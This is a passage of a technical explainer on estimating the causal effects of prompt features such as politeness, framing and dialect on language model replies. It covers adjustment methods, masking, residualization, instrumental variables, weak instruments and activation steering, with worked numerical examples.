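| Curt, easy | 100 | 92% | 5 | 8 |
| Curt, hard | 400 | 60% | 1.25 | 0.5 |

With the first set of weights, the polite completion rate is (400 × 1.25 × 0.88 + 100 × 5 × 0.66) / 1,000 = 77%. The curt rate is 76%, so the effect is again +1 point. With the second set, the polite rate is 83.6% and the curt rate is 85.6%, so the effect is −2 points, the same as the effect found earlier for the polite users' own prompts.

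Regression fails if the model of the output is wrong, and weighting fails if the propensity scores are wrong. The doubly robust estimator combines them:

τ* = E[g(1, a^c(X*)) − g(0, a^c(X*))] + E[γ(a(X), a^c(X)) × (Y − g(a(X), a^c(X)))]

The second term adds back the outcome model's weighted errors. Suppose the outcome model ignores difficulty and predicts 83.6% for every polite prompt and 66.4% for every curt one. The first term is then the raw gap of 17.2 points. The weighted errors average −6.6 points for polite prompts and +9.6 points for curt ones, so the second term is −16.2 points and the total is +1. If the outcome model is right and the weights are wrong, the errors average zero in every row of the table, so the second term is zero and the total is still +1.

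Lin and colleagues train both models on one part of the data and apply them to another, so that neither can memorize the texts it is applied to.

### Too little information or too much

Besides difficulty, real prompts differ in topic, length, clarity and much else. Analysts therefore replace a^c(X) with a representation, which Lin and colleagues write as a_s^c(X). This representation might be counts of words in a few dozen categories, an embedding of several hundred numbers, or a list of facts that a language model extracted from the text.

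If the representation leaves out a confounder, the estimate is biased. The doubly robust estimator does not prevent this, because both of its models use the same representation. Lin and colleagues demonstrated this bias on Amazon reviews, whose "helpful" votes they simulated from ten categories of words. They treated one category as the feature and adjusted for between two and nine of the others. The estimate came closer to the true effect as they adjusted for more categories.

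Overlap also got worse, though only slightly in that dataset. It can get much worse with an embedding of the whole prompt. The embedding reflects "could you" and "please" along with everything else, so a classifier can use it to tell polite prompts from curt ones almost perfectly. Propensity scores then approach 0 or 1, and some weights become very large. If one polite prompt among 1,000 has a propensity score of 0.002, its weight is 500, and whether its reply is complete changes the estimated polite rate by 50 points.

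Neubrander and colleagues call this the confounder trap and give a bound on how bad it must be. Let e be the probability that a prompt has the feature, given its representation. The best possible classifier guesses whichever answer is more likely, so its error rate R is the average of min(e, 1 − e). Every prompt with e between α and 1 − α adds at least α to that average. Therefore

share of prompts with e between α and 1 − α ≤ R / α

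If a classifier identifies tone with 1% error and α is 0.1, at most 10% of the prompts are usable for comparison. Any classifier's error on new prompts can replace R, since the best possible error is no higher.

In the example, someone who knew only the difficulty would guess "polite" for easy requests and "curt" for hard ones, and would be wrong 20% of the time. If a classifier can predict tone from a representation with only a 1% error, the representation must contain information about tone that difficulty doesn't provide. With real prompts, nobody knows the error rate of predicting from the true confounders alone, so the analyst can't tell how much of a classifier's accuracy comes from them.

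The bound can show that there is too little overlap, but not that there is enough. An error of 20% with α = 0.1 gives a limit of 200%, which rules out nothing. The usual propensity score range of 0.1 to 0.9 is also misleading when the feature is rare. Only 5.6% of the Claude.ai conversations described earlier were polite, so a representation with no information about tone would give every one of them a propensity score of 0.056. That is outside the range, but the comparison would still be sound because all the polite prompts would have the same weight. When polite prompts are rare, it helps to estimate the effect for the mix of prompts that polite users send. Lin and colleagues point out that this requires only that every kind of polite prompt also occurs in a curt form, not the reverse.

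Their second dataset shows how hard it is to choose a representation when the true effect is unknown. They used Reddit posts to compare two weight-loss drugs, whose true effect was known from a clinical trial. Reducing two large embeddings to 200 numbers each improved overlap and moved both estimates inside the trial's confidence interval. But with every representation they tried, the 95% confidence interval for the estimate included both the true effect and zero, so they could not tell from the data which representation was best.

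### Masking the words that define the feature

One approach is to remove the feature from the text before building the representation. Suppose the feature is positive sentiment, defined by a list of words such as "loved" and "hated". Neubrander and colleagues remove the listed words, so "I loved this book" and "I hated this book" become identical, but we can still adjust for the difference between a book and a film. They prove that this preserves overlap if the remaining text carries no information about the feature beyond what the confounders carry.

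A test of deletion used simulated documents with a true effect of 0.5. The raw difference was off by 0.110. Weighting by a representation of the full text gave an error of 0.090, and 99.98% of the propensity scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9. After masking, the error was below 0.01 and only 1.7% of the scores were that extreme.

Deletion works well for methods that only count words, but it disrupts the word order that a language model relies on. So for language models, Neubrander and colleagues replace each listed word with a blank marker. The markers can themselves reveal the feature, for example if only texts with the feature contain one. To limit this, the team trains the model on masked text but applies it to the original text, a version of the method that the proof no longer covers.

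They tested the masking method on about 13,500 texts from Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes. Depending on the simulation, 87% to 98% of propensity scores fell between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with 2% to 6% for the TI-estimator, an earlier method that trains a language model on the full text. Part of this gap is by design, because the masking method is trained to keep 90% of scores in that range and is penalized for scores outside it. The accuracy of the estimates is better evidence that masking helps. With a yes-or-no outcome and strong confounding, masking reduced the bias from 0.235 to 0.100, which is still more than 40% of the original, while the TI-estimator's bias was around 0.2.

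### Removing the feature from an embedding

Another approach leaves the text alone and removes the feature from the embedding. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) call this residualization. They predict each number in the embedding from whether the text has the feature, then subtract the prediction. When the feature is either present or absent, this means subtracting the average embedding of each group, so texts with and without the feature have the same average afterwards.

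The trouble is that confounders also differ between the groups on average, and the subtraction removes that difference too. In the example, code an easy request as 1 and a hard one as 0. The average is 0.8 among polite prompts and 0.2 among curt ones. After subtraction, the four kinds of prompt have these values:

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Curt | 0.8 | −0.2 |

Both groups now average zero on these values, so a linear regression that adjusts for them corrects nothing and returns the raw gap of 17.2 points instead of +1. A more flexible method can identify the tone of every prompt because all four values are different, so overlap fails completely. Real embeddings contain many noisy numbers, so the results will usually be less extreme.

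Neubrander and colleagues observed the linear version of this failure when they tested LEACE, which erases all linear information about a feature from a representation. LEACE restored overlap, but the estimates had the same error as the raw difference.

Feldman and colleagues' own results look much better. They had language models write 607,500 replies to speeches, political advertisements and online comments while they turned up one internal feature of the model, such as insults, by varying amounts. Embeddings of the replies predicted almost perfectly whether the feature was strong or weak. In simulations with a true average effect of 5, adjusting for residualized embeddings gave much smaller errors than adjusting for the full embeddings.

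However, they built the simulated outcomes from the residualized embeddings. These embeddings have the same average in both groups, so there was little confounding left to remove. The method also adjusted for exactly the variables that determined the outcome. The simulations show that adjusting for a full embedding is harmful, but they don't show that residualizing removes confounding in real data.

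They also prove that the bias is at most 2Lδ, where δ measures how much the rest of the text still differs between the groups after adjustment and L measures how strongly the outcome responds to such differences. Calculating δ requires observing the rest of the text separately from the feature, but the original problem is that the two can't be separated.

### Using a language model's internal state

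In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2026) have an open-weight language model write the texts, or repeat existing texts word for word, and record the model's internal state as it does so. This avoids training a representation from scratch. For Llama 3 8B, they use the 4,096 numbers associated with the last token. The model's output depends entirely on its internal state, so in principle that state contains every property of the text.

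The internal state also contains the feature, so adjusting for it directly would destroy overlap. Imai and Nakamura instead train a neural network to compress the internal state into a smaller summary, the "deconfounder", that helps predict the outcome once the feature is known. The network receives the feature separately, so the summary doesn't have to encode it. They calculate propensity scores from the summary only after fixing it, because training a network to predict the outcome and the feature together would put the feature back into the summary. They then apply the doubly robust estimator.

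The main assumption is separability, which means that the confounders must not determine the feature and changing the feature must not change the confounders. In one simulation, the feature was whether a politician's biography mentioned military service, and the confounders were its topic and sentiment. The method had little bias, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time. When the feature and a confounder were topics that shared many typical words, every method failed, including this one. Many of the propensity scores were close to zero, which was some warning of the failure.

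They also reanalysed a survey in which voters rated real biographies from 0 to 100. Their method estimated that military service raised ratings by 4.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 8.6). Two earlier methods, which train a smaller language model, BERT, on the texts, gave estimates of −4.3 and +45.7 points. The 45.7-point estimate is hardly believable, and both BERT methods produced propensity scores outside 0.01 to 0.99 for all 5,291 observations. The 4.9-point estimate is plausible, but the true effect is unknown.

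The approach may suit prompts better than texts written for people. If the model under study has open weights, the researcher can record its internal state as it processes each prompt, and anything in the prompt that affects the reply must pass through that state. This doesn't make the feature separable, though, and recording the state only at the last token may lose some of the information.

### A test with human editors

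These methods need testing on real text with a known effect. *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text* (Tierney, Katta and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test for intellectual humility, defined there as respecting other views, considering counterarguments and admitting uncertainty. One group of people wrote 343 arguments about gun control, climate change or immigration, about half of them humble. A second group edited each argument to reverse its humility and leave everything else unchanged. A third group rated the originals and the edits without needing to know which was which.

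The estimated effect is the average difference in ratings between the humble and non-humble versions of the same argument. If the editors changed nothing else, every confounder cancels. On a five-point scale, humility made arguments seem 0.57 points less aggressive, 0.17 less informative and 0.16 less persuasive to the reader. It had no clear effect on the other three ratings.

The design uses people instead of a model to rewrite the text, so it shares the main weakness of rewriting. Tierney and colleagues removed the 6% of edits that changed humility in the wrong direction, but they did not similarly check for other changes. In their example, the claim that gun control "needs to be passed immediately" became "should be passed soon" in the humble version, which made the demand less urgent as well as less certain.

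To test adjustment methods, they selected texts so that humility correlated with respectfulness, and changed the ratings so that respectful texts scored higher. They then checked which methods could recover the effect found by comparing the paired versions. Weighting based on a bag of words, which counts each word and ignores order, consistently recovered it. The two methods based on language models failed. TextCause estimated almost no effect for any rating, and the TI-estimator gave results close to the raw difference.

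Tierney and colleagues blame the failures mainly on poor overlap, but their figures only partly support this. In one run, 83% of the propensity scores from the bag of words fell between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with 67% to 85% of those from the TI-estimator, depending on the rating. The TI-estimator failed even on ratings where its overlap was about as good as that of the bag of words. They suggest that its representation also missed the confounding, an explanation that fits its results better.

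The bag of words probably succeeded because a classifier trained on word counts from fewer than 2,000 short texts couldn't predict humility well enough to eliminate overlap. Two texts with identical words can't differ in humility, so a perfect classifier would give every text a propensity score of 0 or 1. With far more data, the classifier might get close to that, and the advantage could disappear. Outcome regression using the same word counts also missed the true effect, and an analyst without the paired versions would not have known which result to believe.

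Respectfulness is also a problematic choice of confounder, because the team's definition of humility includes respect for other views. A method that removed all the influence of respectfulness could therefore remove part of humility's effect.

### Tone and framing

Humility is the closest of these features to tone. Neubrander and colleagues defined their features by word lists, and Imai and Nakamura identified military service by the words "military", "veteran" and "army". Success with such features doesn't show that a method will work for politeness, which also depends on grammar and context. Deleting "could you please" from "Could you please summarize this?" leaves "summarize this?", a command with a question mark, which a classifier can learn to recognize.

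A broader form of masking could still work for tone. Neubrander and colleagues' proof covers any transformation that removes the feature's own traces, not just deleting words. An analyst could have a language model reduce each prompt to a fixed list of facts, such as its topic, the task, its difficulty and whether the user attached a document. Lin and colleagues tested such a list in the weight-loss study, using seven facts GPT-3.5 extracted from each post. By their measure, it was one of the two representations whose estimates were most robust to missing information. A list that omits tone should preserve overlap, but the analyst has to think of every important confounder. The extracting model might also rate a request as easier because it is polite, and the list would then contain information about tone again.

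Imai and Nakamura's method doesn't require naming the confounders. Its separability assumption is plausible for tone if the confounders are general properties such as topic and length, since a request on any topic can be polite or curt. Residualizing is less promising because politeness is usually correlated with particular tasks and users, and the subtraction also removes differences in task and user.

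Framing is harder for all of these methods. Changing the slant of a question usually changes what it asks, so a representation that records what the user is asking also records the slant. Leaving the question out of the representation restores overlap, but the estimate then combines the effect of the slant with the effect of asking a different question. Adjustment can isolate a frame only when it is separate from the question, as when the question follows the sentence "Many people consider this policy harmful." In that case, a researcher with query access could delete the sentence instead of adjusting for the rest of the text.

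Query access also makes it easy for a researcher to repeat the test that Tierney and colleagues ran. The researcher carefully edits a few hundred requests into polite and curt versions and runs them all to measure the effect of politeness. The researcher then discards most of the curt versions of easy requests and most of the polite versions of hard ones, which makes difficulty a known confounder. If an adjustment method can't recover the measured effect from the remaining data, researchers should not trust it with a log. A method that passes this test may still fail if the log contains other confounders.

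### Two applications to prompts

Two 2026 papers apply these statistical tools to prompts for language models. In *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) try to choose the best instructions for each question without running every candidate. They represent the question by an embedding x and the instructions by an embedding z. They predict both the score and z from x alone, subtract these predictions from the actual values, and model the remaining score as θ(x) times the remainder of z. This is meant to stop instructions from looking good just because they were tried on easy questions.

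Difficulty could not confound the comparison in their data, because every set of instructions was tested on every question. The mathematics dataset has 185 questions, 201 sets of instructions and 37,185 scores, which is exactly 185 × 201, and the other two datasets are complete in the same way. Their method beat the alternatives on all three benchmarks, and replacing the causal model with an ordinary predictive one made the results worse. The method is therefore useful for choosing instructions, but the improvement can't come from removing confounding by difficulty. The estimates also don't isolate the effect of any one prompt feature, since z summarizes the instructions as a whole.

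*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) studies individual edits made by prompt optimizers, programs that repeatedly revise a prompt to improve a model's score. Gong and Wen weighted 2,095 pairs of prompts, before and after a revision, by the probability of each type of edit given the earlier prompt's length, number of examples, room for improvement and other recorded facts. They capped the weights at 10 to keep any single pair from dominating. On mathematics questions, revisions that added instructions such as "make sure to" or "do not" were associated with a change in accuracy 10.3 points worse than that of other revisions.

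They call such results "adjusted associational contrasts rather than causal effects", for good reason. An optimizer may add these instructions when a prompt is already performing badly, and the weights can't account for unrecorded parts of that prompt's history. One revision also often makes several kinds of edit at once. Most of the 10.3 points come from one of the two mathematics datasets.

A small experiment shows how such an estimate differs from a direct test. In the optimizer data, adding step-by-step reasoning language was associated with a 4.8-point lower change in accuracy on mathematics questions, which was not statistically significant. When Gong and Wen added a structured step-by-step instruction themselves and ran 25 mathematics questions on a small Qwen model, correct answers rose from 7 (28%) to 15 (60%). The two results don't strictly conflict, because the model and the wording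 were different, and some of the "reasoning" language in the optimizer data was only a label inside an example. But the passages added in the optimizer data could be deleted, so running the revised prompts with and without them would have measured their effect on those prompts directly, without propensity scores.

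## Instrumental variables

Statistical adjustment corrects only for confounders the analyst has recorded, and conversation logs omit many, including system prompts and stored memory. An instrumental variable can deal with unrecorded confounders. A well-known example is the US draft lottery during the Vietnam War. Men who served differed from men who didn't in ways that also affect how long people live, so simply comparing their death rates is misleading. But the lottery assigned draft numbers at random, and a man's number changed his chance of serving. If men whose numbers were more likely to be called later died at a higher rate, and the number could affect their deaths only through military service, then service must have caused the extra deaths.

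A study of prompts could use a coin flip in the same way. On heads, the researcher asks a writer to word a request politely, and on tails the researcher doesn't mention tone. The flip is random, so it can't be confounded with the difficulty of the request or anything else about it.

No published study appears to have used an instrumental variable to estimate how a prompt feature affects a language model's output. In the closest work, Chen et al. and Feldman et al. use statistical adjustment instead. So does *Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes* (2026), which links the formality of a prompt to the formality of the headline a model writes in reply. *IV Co-Scientist* (2026) uses language models to suggest instruments for questions in economics, such as whether schooling raises earnings. The case for using instruments on prompts is therefore based on theory and on data collected for other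 purposes.

### The ratio estimator

In an earlier example, a model treats 80% of politely worded requests as polite, but only 10% of curtly worded ones. It gives complete replies to the politely worded requests 7 percentage points more often. The instrument Z is the wording (1 for polite, 0 for curt), the feature T is whether the model treats the request as polite, and Y is whether the reply is complete. We want to find the effect of T on Y.

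Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1993), in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*, which a journal published in 1996, showed that under a few assumptions an instrument gives the average effect for one group, the compliers. These are the units whose feature changes with the instrument. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide for experimenters, names three other groups. In the example, the groups could have these sizes:

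| Group | Treated as polite when worded politely | Treated as polite when worded curtly | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliers | Yes | No | 70% |
| Always-takers | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Never-takers | No | No | 20% |
| Defiers | No | Yes | 0% |

The wording doesn't change how the model treats always-takers or never-takers. If wording can affect completion only through that treatment, these requests have the same completion rate under both wordings. The whole 7-point gap must then come from the compliers, who make up 70% of the requests. So 7 = 0.70 × the effect among compliers, which is therefore 10 points. The general formula, as Imbens and Rubin, in *Estimating Outcome Distributions for Compliers in Instrumental Variable Models*, write it, is

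effect among compliers = (E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[T | Z = 1] − E[T | Z = 0])

The numerator is the reduced form, the instrument's effect on the output. The denominator is the first stage, the instrument's effect on the feature.

The formula needs four conditions. Relevance means the instrument changes the feature, since otherwise the formula divides by zero. Independence means the instrument is unrelated to the confounders. The exclusion restriction means the instrument affects the output only through the feature. Monotonicity means there are no defiers.

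Sarcasm could produce defiers. A model might take "Could you possibly be bothered to read the file this time?" as rude, and a plain "Read the file" as polite enough. Suppose 75% of requests are compliers with an effect of 10 points, 5% are defiers with an effect of 30 points, and 5% are always-takers. The model still treats 80% of the politely worded requests and 10% of the curt ones as polite, so the first stage is 0.70, as before. But the reduced form is now 0.75 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = 6 points, and the ratio is 6 / 0.70 ≈ 8.6 points, less than the effect among either compliers or defiers.

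In a study of people, each person usually sees only one version of the text, so researchers can't identify the defiers. With a model, they can run both versions of every request and count how often the version meant to be more polite comes across as less polite. They can also measure relevance in the same runs and ensure independence by assigning the instrument at random, but exclusion is much harder to establish.

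### Which requests the estimate describes

Angrist and Imbens (1995), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, proved that a valid instrument does not by itself identify any meaningful average effect. With an added condition on how units respond to the instrument, such as monotonicity, it identifies the average effect only for the units whose treatment it changes. They call this the local average treatment effect.

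Different instruments can therefore give different answers, even if all are valid. In the earlier table, politeness lowered the completion rate by 4 points on easy requests and raised it by 6 on hard ones. A reminder to be polite that changes the tone of easy requests only will give a ratio of −4, while one that changes only hard requests will give +6. Neither result applies to users who are always polite or to users who ignore every reminder, although an auditor may care about both groups.

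This limitation is less serious with query access. When the feature is the model's perception of politeness, the researcher can run both wordings of each request, list the compliers, and check whether they are mostly easy or mostly hard requests. An analyst with only a log sees each user either with or without the reminder, and so can't tell which individual requests it changed.

### Why random assignment does not ensure exclusion

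Randomly assigning an instrument does not guarantee that it is valid, though people often assume it does. Imbens and Wooldridge (2007) show why in a set of lecture notes. They write Y(z, t) for the outcome when the instrument is z and the feature is t, which gives four potential outcomes. Random assignment makes the instrument independent of all four, but it does not ensure exclusion, which requires Y(0, t) to equal Y(1, t) for each t.

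Economists have used rainfall as an instrument for war to estimate how war affects a country's progress. *IV Co-Scientist* recounts that later research cast doubt on this approach because rainfall can affect progress directly.

Prompts have the same problem in a particularly strict form. An instrument that works through the wording changes a prompt from (0, c) to (1, c′), where c and c′ are the rest of the text, and the model reads every token that changes. Exclusion requires that the change from c to c′ not affect the output. An instrument that met this requirement would change the feature and nothing else that the model responds to, which would be a clean edit, and inseparable features have no clean edits. A text-based instrument can therefore give the right answer for the feature as written only if its side effects happen to cancel out.

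No instrument can change a prompt's dialect while its grammar, vocabulary and spelling stay fixed, because changing the dialect means changing at least one of them.

Exclusion is a little more plausible when the feature is something the model perceives, because the wording and the perception are then distinct. It could hold if the model responds to the wording only through what it perceives. However, Yang and colleagues point out that a prompt can convey a patient's gender through pronouns or an explicit statement, and the model may respond to which of these is used, apart from the gender it perceives.

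### Candidate instruments

The table rates five possible instruments on the three conditions that are easier to check.

| Instrument | Feature it should change | Relevance | Independence | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to a separate writer | Politeness of the request | Strong if the writer complies | Yes, with a coin flip | Plausible |
| Change to a chat interface | Politeness of users' requests | Probably weak | Only if the company randomizes it | Plausible, but hard to check in a log |
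| The feature as written | The feature as perceived | Usually strong | Yes for matched rewrites; otherwise needs adjustment for the rest of the text | Can be checked by running both versions |
| Cue, such as a name | The model's inference about the user | From nearly zero to nearly complete | Yes, if assigned at random | Can be checked by running both versions |
| Change to internal activations | The feature as perceived | Depends on the strength of the change | Yes | Depends on how perception is measured |

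Exclusion is doubtful for all five. When a researcher gives a random instruction to a separate writer, the model under study never sees the instruction, but it does see everything the writer changed as a result. Imai and Nakamura warn that when the writer is a language model, an instruction about one concept can also change others, because the model has learned which concepts go together in real text. For example, a writer who tries to be polite may also explain the task more fully. If the instruction raises the share of polite requests by 70 percentage points, and the fuller explanations raise the completion rate by 1.4 points, the ratio will be 1.4 / 0.70 = 2 points too high.

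Exclusion can also fail for units whose feature doesn't change. In *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models*, Jones argues that violations are likely among always-takers and never-takers in some common situations. For example, a writer who is always polite might respond to the instruction by adding a paragraph of background. The request would have been polite anyway, so politeness can't explain any improvement in the reply. The formula still attributes the improvement to the compliers, the writers whose tone changed.

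An interface change could work as an instrument for analysing logged conversations. Suppose a company shows half its users, chosen at random, a message box with the example "Could you please…" in grey, and the log records who saw it. Lawyers and shoppers are then about equally common in both halves, and so are long and short system prompts. This is an advantage over adjustment, because the analyst doesn't need to know what the system prompts contain. If the company instead gives everyone the new box on the same date, the analyst has to compare earlier conversations with later ones, and the model may have changed too.

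Even with random assignment, the example might change more than politeness. Suppose it raises the share of polite requests from 6% to 16% and the completion rate from 66.0% to 66.3%. The ratio is then 0.3 / 0.10 = 3 points. But if users who see a full sentence also describe their task in more detail, and this accounts for 0.2 of the 0.3 points, the effect of politeness is only 1 point. A button that only inserts the word "please" would avoid this problem, but the researcher could then insert "please" into the prompts directly, without needing an instrument.

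The third candidate comes from an extension of the adjustment method by Imai and Nakamura. In their study, readers of politicians' biographies may disagree about what counts as a military background. The extension uses whether the text contains the feature as an instrument for whether each reader perceives it. It first adjusts for the rest of the text, then divides the difference in ratings by the difference in how often readers perceive the feature. Unmeasured reader characteristics can influence both perception and rating without biasing the result.

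They consider monotonicity reasonable here, since a reader shouldn't notice military service in a biography that doesn't mention it. They are less confident about exclusion, because the text may influence readers who don't notice the feature. Exclusion could also fail for a language model. "Could you summarize this?" is a question, and a model might answer questions more fully than commands whether or not it treats them as polite.

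Measuring perception is also awkward with people. If researchers ask readers whether they noticed the military service and then ask for a rating, the first question draws attention to the service and may change the rating. A researcher can ask a model in a separate session, so the question can't affect the reply. As before, though, the answer comes from a different task.

The fourth candidate, a cue such as a name, carries more than the attribute it is meant to signal. According to Tonneau and colleagues, names convey socioeconomic status along with race, and dialect varies with formality and geography. A plain statement of the user's race brings in the fewest other properties and has by far the strongest first stage. GPT-5.2 almost always classified users as Black when the prompt said they were. If it almost never does so when the prompt says they are White, the first stage is close to 1,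 so dividing by it barely changes the result for the best instrument in the study.

### Several features at once

Most instruments change several features together, so a researcher may prefer to estimate all the effects at once. This requires at least as many instruments as features, and the instruments have to change the features in different proportions.

Suppose politeness adds 2 points to the completion rate, each extra word adds 0.2 points, and nothing else matters. The researcher doesn't know this and tries two instructions on writers. "Be polite" raises the share of polite requests by 0.6 and adds 10 words on average. "Give more detail" raises the polite share by 0.1 and adds 30 words. The completion rate rises by 3.2 points with the first instruction and 6.2 with the second. If β₁ is the effect of politeness and β₂ the effect of a word, then

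0.6β₁ + 10β₂ = 3.2

0.1β₁ + 30β₂ = 6.2

The solution is β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 0.2, which are the correct values. With only the first instruction, the researcher would have attributed the whole change to politeness and estimated its effect as 3.2 / 0.6 = 5.3 points.

A third instruction that raises the polite share by 0.3 and adds 5 words could not replace the second. It changes both features exactly half as much as "Be polite" does, so its equation is the first one divided by two. Even an instruction with slightly different proportions makes the estimate very sensitive to sampling noise. If the third instruction adds 6 words instead of 5, the completion rate rises by 1.8 points, and the first and third equations still give β₁ = 2. But if noise makes the measured rise 1.9 points, the estimate of β₁ falls to 0.3. The same error of 0.1 in the second equation would only have changed the estimate from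 2 to 1.9.

These equations assume that each feature has the same effect on every request and that the effects add up. The researcher also has to list every feature that the instructions change. A polite request may be clearer than a curt one and may give a reason, so the researcher needs another instrument for clarity and another for giving a reason. Any feature missing from the list violates exclusion, as length did when there was only one equation.

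### Weak instruments

An instrument is weak if it changes the feature only slightly. Weak instruments make violations of exclusion much more harmful, which van Kippersluis and Rietveld (2018), in *Beyond plausibly exogenous*, show with two equations. Let β be the effect of the feature, π the first stage, and γ the direct effect of the instrument on the output. The instrument then changes the output by βπ + γ in total. Dividing by π gives

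ratio = β + γ / π

Suppose a name changes a model's inference about the user's race in 10% of prompts, which is realistic given how rarely names led the models in the study by Tonneau and colleagues to infer a Black user. Suppose the name also has a direct effect of 0.5 percentage points on the answers, perhaps because it suggests the user's age. The error in the estimate is then 0.5 / 0.10 = 5 percentage points, so the researcher would report an effect of 5 points even if the inferred race had no effect.

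A weak instrument also makes the ratio unstable when the first stage is small compared with its own sampling error. Economists measure an instrument's strength with the F statistic, which for a single instrument is roughly the square of the first stage divided by its standard error. *A New Perspective on Weak Instruments* (2021) recommends an F of at least 50 and says that ordinary regression with good controls may be a better choice below that.

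Querying a model many times reduces sampling error but doesn't fix violations of the exclusion restriction. If a model infers that the user is Black for 15% of prompts with one name and 5% with another, about 875 independent prompts per name give a first-stage F-statistic of 50. With 100,000 prompts per name, F exceeds 5,000 and the confidence interval becomes very narrow. But if the exclusion violation biases the estimate by 5 points, it does so at any sample size, so the interval will probably exclude the true effect.

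A strong instrument can therefore be a better choice even if its direct effect is somewhat larger. Van Kippersluis and Rietveld mention simulations by Small and Rosenbaum that support this. For example, a statement of the user's race with a first stage of 0.98 and a direct effect of 1 point would produce an error of about 1 point, even though its direct effect is twice that of the name. However, the result would describe how a model treats users who state their race, which may differ from how it treats users whose race it infers.

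### The zero-first-stage test

Sometimes researchers can find a group in which the instrument doesn't change the feature. If exclusion holds, the instrument shouldn't change the output in that group either. Van Kippersluis and Rietveld call this the zero-first-stage test.

In a classic study, Angrist and Krueger estimated the effect of schooling on earnings using a man's quarter of birth as an instrument, because compulsory schooling laws made it affect how long he stayed in school. Bound and Jaeger later found that earnings also varied with quarter of birth among men born in the nineteenth century, whom those laws did not affect. This suggests that quarter of birth influences earnings in some way other than through schooling.

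OLMo2 provides a similar test of dialect as an instrument for inferred race. Tonneau and colleagues found that it never classified a user as Black from African American English, so the measured first stage is zero. Yet its answers changed more with dialect than any other model's in the study. The ratio of its average answer for African American English to its average answer for standard English was 1.04, 1.08 and 0.92 on the three tasks. If the classifications are accurate, something in the dialect other than inferred race must have changed the answers, which violates exclusion.

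One reply is that asking a model what it infers may not reveal what it represents internally. Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that such answers may reflect superficial rules of thumb or the way the question is framed. OLMo2's results support this, since it failed to classify about a third of users as Black even when the prompt said they were. Since the classification missed information stated in the prompt, it could also have missed a weaker inference from dialect.

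Even if OLMo2 does make a hidden inference, the exclusion restriction may fail. Translating prompts into African American English also lowered their reading level, and reading level predicted OLMo2's answers in all three tasks after controlling for inferred race. This suggests that dialect could change the answers through its sentence structure and vocabulary, whatever the model infers about the user, although the evidence is only correlational and the control relies on the same doubtful classifications.

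The ratio estimator doesn't work here. It is undefined when the first stage is zero. If the measured first stage is smaller than the true one, the researcher divides by too small a number and exaggerates the effect. For example, if a model's classifications capture only half of the inferences that a cue changes, the estimated effect will be twice the true one, even if exclusion holds.

The OLMo2 result also doesn't show how large the direct effect of dialect is in LLaMA-3.1 or GPT-5.2, because models may respond differently to the same unfamiliar spelling. Finding no effect in a zero-first-stage group would not prove that the exclusion restriction holds, since the instrument might have a direct effect only in the other groups.

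### Allowing for a small direct effect

A researcher who doubts that the direct effect is exactly zero doesn't have to discard the instrument. Conley, Hansen and Rossi (2012), in *Plausibly Exogenous*, developed methods for relaxing the exclusion restriction. The researcher replaces the assumption that γ = 0 with a plausible value, range or distribution for γ. From the formula above,

β = (reduced form − γ) / π

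Suppose a name changes the inferred race in 10% of prompts and raises the rate of "yes" answers by 1.2 percentage points. The ordinary ratio is 1.2 / 0.10 = 12 points. If the researcher thinks the direct effect of the name lies between −0.5 and +0.5 points, the effect of the inferred race lies between (1.2 − 0.5) / 0.10 = 7 and (1.2 + 0.5) / 0.10 = 17 points. The sign of the effect becomes uncertain only if the direct effect could be as large as 1.2 points. If a cue changed the inference in every prompt, the same assumption would widen the range by only half a point on each side. Sampling error widens the range in both cases.

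The result depends on the chosen range, and the method does not include a way to choose it. Van Kippersluis and Rietveld suggest estimating γ in a zero-first-stage group and using that estimate in the full sample. In their example, a pupil's Catholic faith is the instrument for attending a Catholic high school in the United States. The ratio estimate was that attending one raised the chance of going to college by 41 percentage points. But Catholic faith also predicted college attendance among pupils who were in public schools in eighth grade, hardly any of whom later went to Catholic high schools. Correcting for this direct effect reduced the estimate to 6 points, with a standard error of 7.

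The correction assumes that the direct effect is the same in the zero-first-stage group as in the full sample. They find this most believable when the first stage is zero by construction. For example, in studies that use genetic variants as an instrument for prostate cancer, the first stage is zero for women because they can't get the disease.

With query access, a researcher can construct such a group for names. Every prompt in it states that the user is Black, and half give the name Tyrone and half the name Scott. The model should infer a Black user in nearly every case, whatever the name, so any difference in the answers is the direct effect of the name. If the difference is 0.4 points, the corrected estimate in the example is (1.2 − 0.4) / 0.10 = 8 points instead of 12. The main worry is that a name might have a different direct effect when the prompt states the user's race. For example,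 "Scott" might suggest something about the class of a Black user that it doesn't suggest about a user whose race is unstated. Repeating the comparison in prompts that state that the user is White would give some indication of how much this matters. Van Kippersluis and Rietveld advise treating the corrected figure as part of a sensitivity analysis that allows for uncertainty about γ, and not relying much on the exact number.

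### Steering a model's activations

The last candidate instrument is activation steering, which leaves the prompt unchanged. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A researcher adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the activations of one layer. To make a vector for politeness, the researcher usually runs pairs of polite and curt prompts and takes the average difference in activations. Adding this vector to the activations for a curt prompt might lead the model to treat the request as polite. Because the prompt is the same, its length and content can't explain the result.

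Exclusion then requires that the vector changes perceived politeness and nothing else that affects the reply. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, show why it is hard to establish what a vector changes. For small changes, adding a vector v with strength α changes the model's output scores by approximately αJv, where J is a matrix that describes how the output responds to the activations. If a nonzero vector v₀ has no effect on the output, then Jv₀ = 0 and J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ produce the same output. When such a v₀ exists, infinitely many vectors steer the model equally well, and we can't tell from the output which one corresponds to politeness.

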